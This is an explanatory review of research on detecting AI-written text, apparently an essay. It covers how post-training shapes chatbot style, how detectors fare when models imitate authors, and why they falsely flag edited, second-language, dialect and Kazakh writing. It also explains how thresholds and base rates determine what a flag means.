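Ordinary chatbot prose currently seems to overlap little with human writing, probably mainly because of post-training. Anand and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flag far more post-trained text than base-model text. They also compared the same texts with a huge index of public writing from before 2023. For each position in a text, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also appears somewhere in the index. On average, these runs were longest in the human continuations, shorter in the base models' and shortest in the post-trained models'. Post-training had therefore moved the models away from human writing by a measure that doesn't rely on a detector. The order was the same for all five kinds of writing, although the differences were smaller for opinion pieces.

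In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one model, OLMo 32B, through the three rounds of its post-training. The model first learns from example answers, then learns to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, and finally is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The researchers gave the base model and the version from each round the openings of 3,353 human-written short stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, and compared the models' continuations with the originals.

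Human authors tend to stay on a subject for several sentences and then jump. The models moved on in more even steps, and more so after each round of training. For the *New Yorker* stories, the unevenness was 8% below the human level for the base model, 15% below after the first round and about 22% below by the end. Surprise and conflict gave way to neutral sentences. The stories came from a magazine, a set of writing workshops and a self-publishing site, and the differences in style between these sources were more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations than in the originals. (The base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it, so the first drop may be partly due to the instruction.)

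This kind of uniformity makes a model easy to detect even if a person might write each of its sentences. If a model uses a style in 95% of its texts and people use it in 1% of theirs, the TV is at least 0.94.

This also weakens the assumption that better models will be harder to detect. Base models learn by predicting mostly human text, so improving them should bring their output closer to it. Post-training has other goals, such as making the model helpful and correct, and a model can get much better at those while its default prose stays unlike anyone's natural writing. But companies choose these goals, and they could train a model to write less like an assistant.

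Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that post-training is responsible for the style of machine text. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style in the output of 13 models and compared the counts with those for ordinary training text. On average, the models used headings about 169 times as often as the training text did, "delve into" about 37 times as often, and em dashes less than a fifth as often. Mahapatra had both base and post-trained versions of four models, and found no statistically significant difference between the two versions of any of them. Mahapatra proposes that the style differs because people mostly ask models for explanatory writing, which has more headings and lists than the average document.

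That is a reasonable explanation for the headings, but the comparison is weak evidence against a post-training effect. In three of the four pairs, the post-trained version's average departure from the training text was larger, at roughly 2.4, 2.7 and 13 times the other version's. A test on 24 features that vary this much could easily miss a real effect. Anand and colleagues avoided the context problem by having both versions continue the same human-written openings, and they still found a large difference.

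Text from base models can also be distinguished from human text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained one detector on human text and on text from eight versions of a model, including the base version. The detector was right 97.33% of the time on the base model's text and 100% of the time on text from some of the post-trained versions. Pangram's low detection rate on base-model text is therefore probably due more to what its developers trained it to find than to any real overlap with human writing.

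### When a model imitates an author

If detectors mostly pick up a model's default style, asking the model for a different style should make them less accurate. The research group Epoch AI tested this in mid-2026. It collected five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 well-known authors, 495 in total, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All of the passages date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

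Epoch AI then had three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write two passages for each author. For the first, Epoch AI gave the model five of the author's real passages and asked for a new one in the same style, on a subject of its choice. For the second, it gave the model only a plain request on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 passages of each kind. Because each pair shares a subject and a model, the main difference between the two passages is the imitation. Epoch AI also removed titles and headings so that the detectors had to rely on the prose.

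Three commercial detectors judged every passage at their default settings:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, plain request (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitation (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of bloggers missed (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Imitations of fiction missed (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
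| Imitations of scientific writing missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors missed almost no AI text written from plain requests. When models imitated an author's style, the detectors missed 13% of texts on average, as The Decoder calculated in *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, and between 24% and 29% in scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rates for imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, the genre in which it also caught the most imitations.

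Most of the imitations failed, even though the models were given five samples of the author's work. Fiction was the hardest to imitate. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, of their three groups of human stories, the professional literary fiction was the furthest from the style that post-trained models converge on. Scientific prose may be easier to imitate because its conventions leave writers fewer choices, but Epoch AI didn't test that explanation.

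The detectors' results on scientific writing disagree too much to show that human and AI text overlap heavily there. Of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, Pangram missed 16 and Originality.ai missed 9, so at least 7 of the passages Pangram missed were detectable. Originality.ai also wrongly flagged only one of the 165 human scientific passages, so the TV between those and Gemini's imitations should be around 0.7 or more. Of GPT-5.5's 33 scientific passages, Originality.ai missed 13 and Pangram only 5. Groups of 33 are small, but these results look more like gaps in what each detector has learned than a limit they share.

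Epoch AI tried only one way of prompting models to imitate a writer, and only on passages of about 500 words. The imitated writers were famous enough that their work was probably in the models' training data, so imitating an unknown student might work less well. Deliberate evasion is a much bigger problem. In tests by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that had been rewritten to get past them.

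### Differences that do not carry over

A classifier can also separate human from AI text very well in one collection by learning a pattern that holds only there. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. They had seven models write counterparts to 12,000 human texts, using six styles of prompt. The human texts were scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. The researchers trained a separate detector on each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt style and kind of text, then tested the detectors on other prompts, models and kinds of text.

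A detector was usually almost perfect on the combination it had trained on, but its accuracy fell substantially on others. Xia and colleagues had already removed headings, bullet points and openings such as "Certainly!", so the detectors had learned something about the prose itself that did not hold elsewhere. To find out what, they measured 80 linguistic features and checked which ones had shifted in the cases where accuracy fell. Verb tenses and pronouns were among the features most closely linked to the drop. In some settings the correlation with a single feature was above 0.7, but no feature explained all the failures.

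In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of text, such as vocabulary variety and readability, using two collections from public detection contests. The classifiers reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect) of 0.97 on one collection and 0.80 on the other. They did much worse on kinds of writing, and on text from AI models, that were not in their training data. The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to each verdict, and found that the most influential features differed markedly between the two collections.

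The choice of texts may explain why the classifiers did better on one collection than the other. In the collection where they did best, much of the human writing is fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and some is by people who were told to disguise their style. The other collection uses Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers and how-to guides. A classifier could score well on the first partly by recognizing old novels, which would not help a journal. Pudasaini and colleagues found that the features that best separated human from machine text within a collection were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and length.

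These were small classifiers trained on narrow data. Commercial developers train on far more varied text, and their detectors generalize better, as the results for plain requests in Epoch AI's test show. But they still have gaps. Pangram's results, for example, were very uneven on abstracts that different models had rewritten.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), which studies detection as models keep changing, gives reason to think that many of these failures can be fixed. It includes sentences from scientific papers and sentences written by language models, some of them under instructions meant to make detection harder. The two are difficult to tell apart by eye. A detector trained on text from the same sources could distinguish them almost perfectly, one sentence at a time, and so could a detector that adapted to the texts it was checking. If single sentences differ that much, whole papers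 must differ at least as much, and scientific papers are the genre where Epoch AI found commercial detectors weakest. The lag that Tewari describes would remain, since detector developers have no samples from a new model until it is available.

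## Human writing that detectors flag: edited text, second-language writers and other cases

A detector may give the same flag to four kinds of text: text generated entirely by a model, a person's draft that a model heavily rewrote, a draft in which a model only corrected the grammar, and text by a person who used no model but happens to write like one. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect, so people often misunderstand detectors' results.

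### Text that a model edited

Karr and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on writing that is partly human and partly AI. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each: a rewrite of the abstract, a rewrite that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag.

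| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewrite of the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewrite that also used the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini rewrote them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%, even though people had done the research and written the first version. Karr and colleagues call these edits "light", but they acknowledge that their prompt went beyond correcting grammar. They told Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. The figures therefore apply to authors who have a chatbot reword a whole abstract, and may be much too high for those who only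 have it correct punctuation.

Evidence on lighter edits is older. Saha and Feizi's *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested 12 detectors on about 14,700 samples of human writing that models had polished to varying degrees. The detectors often flagged even minimally polished text, and they struggled to distinguish light polishing from heavy.

Such a flag is correct if a journal bans AI wording altogether, but if the journal allows AI help with language, it casts suspicion on someone who followed the rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found no detector that could enforce the more permissive rule. Pangram flagged none of the reviews written without AI, and GPTZero flagged 1%, but no detector consistently grouped AI-polished reviews with human ones. In one comparison, the best performer, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 70% of fully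 AI-generated reviews at a setting that wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

Both detectors also give authors the wrong incentive. They miss nearly all AI-written abstracts that have been reworked by a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, so they are far more likely to flag an author who has a chatbot improve their own draft than one who has it write everything and then disguises the result.

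Some developers have responded by adding labels between "human" and "AI". According to EdTech Chronicle, version 3.0 of Pangram's detector can label sections as lightly or moderately AI-assisted. Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2 but reduced its output to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5, which discards this information. A user who does the same will treat an edited paper like a generated one. Even with a middle label, edited text is hard to identify. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* reports that models leave a consistent stylistic trace when they write, but not when they edit.

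### Why theology gets more flags than chemistry

The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which authors from 2023 to 2025 used AI. The rates of 14.9% and 8.9% are therefore not false positive rates. The rates also vary widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent abstracts in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology.

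Karr and colleagues suspect that vocabulary affects the scores. Scores tended to rise with the share of long words and of words from a standard list of academic vocabulary, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. However, these correlations cover both the originals and Gemini's rewrites, so they can't show what affects the scores of purely human writing.

Pangram flagged none of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If theologians' ordinary style triggered it, it should have flagged some of those too. It seems more likely that many recent authors in these fields had a model revise their abstracts. Pangram is also somewhat more sensitive to AI rewriting in theology, where it flagged 92.4% of the recent rewrites, than in chemistry, where it flagged 73.7%, but that difference is much too small to explain a twelvefold gap between the originals. People may also have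 started to write more like the models they use, an influence that Geng and Poibeau mention, in which case some of the recent flags would be on unaided human writing.

### Second-language writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the best-known accusation of bias in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays, which came from a Chinese educational forum. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) gives an average of 5.1% for the American essays.

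All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had much lower perplexity than the rest. Liang and colleagues suggested that detectors penalize writers with a limited range of expression in English. Liang retells the study in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) and reports that richer wording reduced the flags on the TOEFL essays, while simpler wording increased them on the American ones.

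This was a serious problem with the detectors of early 2023, but the study had only 179 essays, and its two groups differed in age, task and source as well as in native language. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) criticized the small sample and repeated the test with 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. For each detector, they estimated how much of its error was associated with gender, race, family income and English-learner status, after accounting for essay length and perplexity.

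Most detectors were more likely to flag English learners, and for four of them the effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter. The other results were mostly small and pointed in different directions. Most detectors flagged students from better-off families more often than students from poorer families. Among English learners, though, non-White students were flagged more often than White students. One weakness of the method is that it holds perplexity constant. If detectors flag learners because their writing is predictable, this adjustment removes part of the effect the method is meant to find.

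The unadjusted scores don't have that problem. On those scores, the three detectors with the largest gaps between learners and other students were poor detectors in general, with AUROCs of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67 on a related set of essays. Desklib, the most accurate detector at 0.99, gave the two groups nearly identical average scores.

Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native writing can be less predictable than native writing, the reverse of the supposed cause of the bias. They compared Czech essays by 450 non-native writers with 450 by native schoolchildren, and the non-native essays had an average log-perplexity of 3.48 against 3.19. A learner's small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so. Czech's complicated word endings give learners many chances to make errors, so in Czech the errors have the larger effect. In Liang and colleagues' English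 essays, the non-native writing was more predictable, with a log-perplexity of 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones.

Al Ali and colleagues tested three types of detector on Czech text and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of them. The simplest, which used only the words a text contained, flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the native ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But it flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It was trained on newspapers, magazines and books, and the unfamiliar type of text affected its false positive rate far more than the writer's native language did.

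Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared texts before and after editing. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native writers had submitted to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works, along with the versions its native-speaking editors sent back. Company policy bans editors from using AI to rewrite. Each pair has the same author and content, so a change in a detector's score must come from the editing rather than from differences between groups of writers.

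Thirteen public detectors scored both versions. The average score shifted by a practically significant amount (at least a fifth of a standard deviation) for only seven of them, rising after editing for four and falling for three. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing reduced the share that MAGE flagged from 21.9% to 8.9% but increased the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 24.7% to 30.1%. Larger edits generally produced larger shifts. Professional editing may therefore make one detector less likely to flag a second-language writer's text and another more likely to flag it.

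The study's false positive rates, which range from 0% to 100%, are less informative because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold of 0.5 throughout. At that threshold, four simple measures of predictability flagged almost every document, edited or not, which a sensible threshold would have prevented. The study also didn't include any commercial detectors.

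### Other languages, dialects and autistic writers

Detectors fail more badly when people use them on a language they weren't built for. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that demonstrably predate ChatGPT, from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student work. Ozaman ran five popular, publicly downloadable detectors, all trained on English, on the test portion.

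The worst detector, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81.4% of the human passages and tended to score human text higher than AI text. Desklib, which did well on American essays, flagged 59.3% of the passages and 79.6% of the student essays and reports. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Another detector flagged nothing, human or AI. Some of the human passages were of poor quality, with missing pieces or signs of machine translation, but that doesn't explain the result, because TMR flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages in a sample that Ozaman checked by hand.

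Raising the thresholds didn't help. When Ozaman adjusted them to give about 1% false positives on Kazakh, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI text, which is little better than guessing. Detectors trained on Kazakh text ranked the passages almost perfectly. But at its default threshold, one of them flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to 50 words. This was partly because the AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had learned to treat short text as a sign of AI.

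Ozaman's final detector, which used different thresholds for different text lengths and several other corrections, flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of AI text from the models in its training data. So a detector can handle Kazakh reasonably well if someone collects the data. As of October 2026, Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Copyleaks did not list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin, whose software many universities use, returned no AI report for it. That spares Kazakh students false accusations from those companies' products, but it may push their universities towards tools that nobody has tested.

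Dialects of English have received less careful study. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) assembled 208,166 pairs of human and AI texts, covering 41 groups of writers and kinds of writing, and tested four open detectors. The Desklib detector's results on student essays were similar for most racial groups and for boys and girls, but its results were very poor on short messages in Singlish (Singaporean English) and African American English.

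*BAID* reports precision and sensitivity but not false positive rates, which can be estimated from them. If there are equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector with precision P and sensitivity S has a false positive rate of S × (1 − P)/P. For Singlish, Desklib's precision was 0.44 and its sensitivity 0.26, which implies that it flagged about 33% of the human messages but only 26% of the AI ones. The same calculation gives false positive rates of about 33% for African American English and 12% for standard American English. These estimates are rough. Basu and colleagues say they scored only the human texts, but that can't be true of the figures they report, because precision and sensitivity both require AI texts. The messages are also so short that any detector would struggle.

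Autistic people have also reported false accusations, including a professor whose emails a correspondent mistook for AI writing. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per thousand posts.

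That difference is small, and it's unclear whether it would appear with a modern detector, because Chambers and Kelley used only the one OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize GPT-2 text. They could not verify who was autistic, which they argue probably hides part of the true gap, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. Predictability doesn't explain the gap, although some autistic people suspect that their formulaic writing is to blame. Posts from the autism forums had, if anything, slightly higher perplexity than the others.

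### How a shared style leads to errors

A detector that learns a style will repeatedly misclassify people who write that way. Some writers will be wrongly flagged only once, by chance, but a person whose normal prose resembles a chatbot's may be suspected every time they submit an essay.

The ideal evidence about who wrote a text is the probability that a model would write it divided by the probability that a person would. Simple perplexity detectors use only the first probability. Suppose a stock sentence in a lab report has a probability of two in a million, whether a model or a chemist is writing. The ratio is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. Now suppose a sentence on an obscure subject has a probability of one in a billion for a model and one in 20 billion for a person. The ratio is 20, which is strong evidence that a model wrote it. A perplexity detector would wrongly rate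 the stock sentence as more likely to be AI-written, because a model is 2,000 times more likely to produce it than the obscure one.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that many trained classifiers make a similar mistake because a language model already represents internally how typical a text is, and training it as a detector mostly amplifies that. Smirnov's detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native English-speaking students at its default threshold, and 33.5% of *New York Times* articles. At a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of the human text in a reference collection, it still flagged 40% of the formal essays.

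Two experiments support this explanation. In one, Smirnov raised a model's *temperature*, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. Of 100 AI texts that the detector had flagged, 86 then passed as human. In the other, correcting the grammar of non-native writers' essays without changing their content raised the detector's scores by 0.15 to 0.21. The same kind of correction had almost no effect on newspaper articles that were already clean, so the essays' scores rose because their wording became more typical, not because they had been edited.

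Smirnov's detectors could easily distinguish non-native essays from AI text, and they made their worst errors on fluent, formal prose. This fits the Czech results, where learners' mistakes made their writing less predictable. On this evidence, detectors do not flag people for being second-language writers, and learners may attract more suspicion as their English improves.

Smirnov goes further and claims that no detector can remove this bias and still recognize text from new models, because typicality is the only signal that carries over from one model to the next. Among 56 detectors, those that generalized best were also the most biased against formal writers. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare a text's predictability with the level expected at that point, are exceptions to the claim because they did not favor informal writers over formal ones. Smirnov also concedes that training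 on enough labelled formal writing by people works, though that writing has to be collected for every group. Pangram's developers do roughly this when they retrain their classifier on human texts it wrongly flagged.

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) notes that strict instructions, editorial rules and website templates also make human writing more uniform. Kirichenko adds that studies of bias compare kinds of writers without comparing the conditions they wrote under. For example, a TOEFL essay answers a set question in a set format, so some of the apparent effect of native language may come from the exam.

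Kirichenko tested this idea on Russian texts by AI models, where the instructions could change while the author stayed the same. Rewording the task lowered the scores from three of the four detection methods and raised the scores from the other. Formatting also had an effect. In one case, removing only the emphasis marks changed which lines the software treated as headings, and a confident "machine" verdict became "human". The experiment shows that scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text, but it doesn't show how large these effects are for human writers.

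### The record of the best commercial detectors

Most of the evidence of bias comes from old or free detectors, and the best commercial products have done much better on ordinary English. Pangram flagged no human text in tests by Desai and colleagues and by Epoch AI. It also flagged none of Karr and colleagues' 306 older abstracts, which are the kind of formal prose that Smirnov's detector would be expected to get wrong. An audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025), which Kirichenko summarizes, found that open detectors flagged up to 78% of human texts and that only one commercial detector still worked when the auditors allowed at most 0.5% false positives.

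A very low overall false positive rate also limits the rate for any large group in the sample. Desai and colleagues found no false positives in 9,687 human texts, so the true rate for similar texts is probably below 3/9,687, or about 0.03%. If second-language writers had written a tenth of those texts, the rate for them could be at most ten times as high, even if every error fell on them. That would be 0.3%, far below the 61% reported in 2023. The limit is looser for smaller groups and does not apply to groups that the sample left out.

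Direct tests of commercial detectors on second-language writers are scarcer. Turnitin, assessing its own product, reports no statistically significant bias against English learners, although Chambers and Kelley note that the company did find a difference on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. An independent test of Pangram or GPTZero on a large set of learners' essays written before ChatGPT would be more convincing and fairly easy to do.

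Second-language writers working in a language that a good commercial detector supports are probably more likely to be flagged because of AI editing than because of their own style. They have more reason than most to ask a chatbot to correct or translate their work, and a detector's result doesn't show an editor why they did it.

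## From score to decision: thresholds and base rates

An editor who can't tell why a manuscript scored high still has to decide what to do about it. The threshold determines which kind of mistake the editor makes more often. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much of the incoming text is AI-written, which no detector can change.

### Moving the threshold

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured both kinds of mistake at a range of thresholds. They took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from about 80 words for the Amazon reviews to about 970 for the novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the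 same topic and of similar length. The researchers scored the human and AI passages with three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one, OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 text.

Pangram's results show the trade-off on a small scale. Its scores run from 0 to 1.

| Pangram's threshold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
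| GPT-4.1 texts missed | 0.45% | 0.75% | 1.31% | 1.36% | 1.61% |
| Claude Opus 4 texts missed | 1.20% | 1.36% | 2.16% | 2.46% | 2.86% |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removed two wrong flags among the 1,992 human passages and let through 17 more of the 1,992 GPT-4.1 passages. Raising it above 0.5 only added misses, because no wrong flags were left to remove.

The same five thresholds affect other detectors quite differently. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of the human texts at all five, and its miss rate barely changed, so almost all its scores must be close to 0 or 1. Originality.ai missed 30% of the Claude Opus 4 texts at a threshold of 0.1 and 42% at 0.9. The RoBERTa detector flagged 90% of human texts even at 0.9.

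The best threshold also depends on the kind of text. For each kind, Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold that gave a detector the widest gap between its sensitivity and its false positive rate. With novels, almost any threshold would have worked for Pangram, which scored the human ones near 0 and the AI ones near 1. With restaurant reviews, the best threshold was about 0.002, so some AI-written reviews must have scored low enough to slip past an ordinary threshold. At these tailored thresholds, the error rates were:

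| | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged (range across kinds of text) | 0–0.8% | 0–2.2% | 0–2.4% | 31–78% |
| AI texts missed (range across kinds of text and models) | 0–2% | 0–4.5% | 0–7% | 0.5–51% |

All three commercial detectors had their worst results on reviews, which were the shortest texts. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% and GPTZero's 3.3%, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Pangram also missed 22% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4, although that was probably two out of nine.

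These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers chose the tailored thresholds using the same texts they reported results on. All the human passages came from public datasets, which the detectors' developers may also have used. One of the short AI-written passages printed in the paper is Claude Sonnet 4 declining to write a joke, which is easy to tell from a person's blog post.

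Sensitivity also depends on whether the writer tries to disguise the AI text. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT, Pangram still missed no more than 5% of each kind of text, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the kind. Both detectors missed nearly all of Karr and colleagues' disguised abstracts, so a detector's sensitivity on one humanizer's output does not reliably predict its sensitivity on another's.

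### Fixing the false positive rate first

Since a score of 0.9 has no common meaning, comparing detectors at the same threshold is unfair to some of them. Jabarian and Imas propose that users start from the error they care about. They call the limit a *policy cap*, and it works like this:

1. Decide what share of human writers it is tolerable to flag, say 0.5%.
2. Run each detector on texts known to be human, and find the lowest threshold at which it stays within that limit.
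3. Compare how much AI text each detector misses at its own threshold.

A 0.5% cap allows about ten wrong flags among the 1,992 human texts. The table gives the share of AI text that each detector missed, as a range across the four models.

| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1–2% | 7–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 1–23% | 100% | over 99% |
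| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–3% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–3% | 97–98% |

The GPTZero column looks alarming because about 14 human passages seem to have received the highest score GPTZero gives, so it could get its false positive rate below 0.71% only by flagging nothing. An institution that could accept a rate of 0.71% would find GPTZero much better than Originality.ai at catching text from three of the four models, but one that required 0.5% couldn't use it at all.

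The sample of 1,992 texts is too small to test the 0.01% cap in the top row. A single wrong flag is a rate of 0.05%, which was the actual rate for Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa under that cap.

Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, a summary from the researchers' business school, presents the cap as something schools and employers can apply in their own settings. They would need to test the detector on their own human-written texts, since a false positive rate measured on old novels may not hold for lab reports. Jabarian and Imas also suggest that schools choose a strict cap so that the detector is unlikely to flag students who use a tool like Grammarly. That seems too hopeful, because the cap limits flags only on text that people wrote unaided, and Karr and colleagues' abstracts showed how differently Pangram can treat the same text once a model has reworded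 it.

At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human texts. The audit's 0.5% cap allowed ten wrong flags, and its procedure lowered the threshold until it reached that limit, which cut misses on GPT-4.1 text from 1.31% to 0.10%. Ten wrong flags for 24 extra catches may be a reasonable exchange when there are as many GPT-4.1 texts as human ones, as in the audit, but few forums or journals have such an even mix.

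### How the base rate changes what a flag means

Three numbers are enough to calculate precision, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. Call the base rate π, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. AI-written texts that the detector flags make up a share sπ of all texts, and human-written texts that it flags make up a share f(1 − π). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the first by the total:

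precision = sπ ÷ [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts and its detector has a sensitivity of 90%.

| Base rate | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 of 100 | about 1 of 9,900 | 99% |

The first two rows show the same detector at the same threshold. If 10% of posts are AI-written, about one flag in 11 is a mistake, and moderators could reasonably treat a flag as strong evidence. If only 1% are, more than half of the flags are mistakes. Whether a detector is reliable therefore depends on where it is used.

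The reason is easier to see with odds. Before the check, the odds that a post is AI-written are π to (1 − π), and a flag multiplies them by s/f. For the detector in the first two rows, s/f is 90. On the first forum, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1. On the second, odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11, slightly below even. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, a flag multiplies the odds by 9,000, which is enough to overcome a very low base rate.

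A useful rule of thumb follows from this: when the base rate is about the same as the false positive rate, around half the flags are wrong, however sensitive the detector is. In the second row, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 48% to 50%. Halving the false positive rate would lift it to 65%. (All of this assumes that the forum knows its rates, and finding them out without relying on the detector itself is a separate problem.)

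Whether Pangram should have lowered its threshold until it reached the 0.5% cap on false positives depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. At the audit's rates for GPT-4.1, moving from a threshold of 0.5 to the capped one in a set of 10,000 texts adds about 60 correct flags and 25 wrong ones if half the texts are AI-written. If 1% are AI-written, it adds about one correct flag and 50 wrong ones. Precision at the lower threshold would still be 67% in the 1% case, but that average includes all the easy cases that the higher threshold already caught. The decision to lower the threshold should depend on the extra texts it flags, and in this case nearly all of them are human-written.

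How sure we need to be before rejecting a post depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly rejecting a person's post is k times as bad as letting an AI-written one through, and a post has probability p of being AI-written, then rejecting it has an expected harm of k(1 − p) and avoids an expected harm of p. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). That means p must be over 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, over 90% if a wrong rejection is nine times as bad, and over 99% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold belongs at the score where p reaches that level, and that score is higher where AI writing is rare.

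Jabarian and Imas's tailored thresholds treat one percentage point of false positives as being as bad as one percentage point of misses, whatever the base rate. If 1% of 10,000 posts are AI-written, a point of false positives is 99 human-written posts wrongly flagged, while a point of misses is one AI-written post.

The base rate also affects the cost of detection. Jabarian and Imas divide each detector's fee by its sensitivity to get a price per AI text caught, which averages about 2.3 cents for Pangram. That is right only if every text checked is AI-written. At a base rate of 1%, the user pays to check about 100 texts for each AI-written one, so each AI text caught costs about $2.28. This is still cheap compared with an editor's time, but it excludes the time spent dealing with false positives.

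### What LessWrong and the EA Forum chose

Two discussion sites that check posts with Pangram made different choices in 2026. In March, LessWrong announced that it would automatically reject posts by established members that scored above a threshold, as it already did for new members. After a few months of watching what the detector caught, the moderators also decided to lower the threshold.

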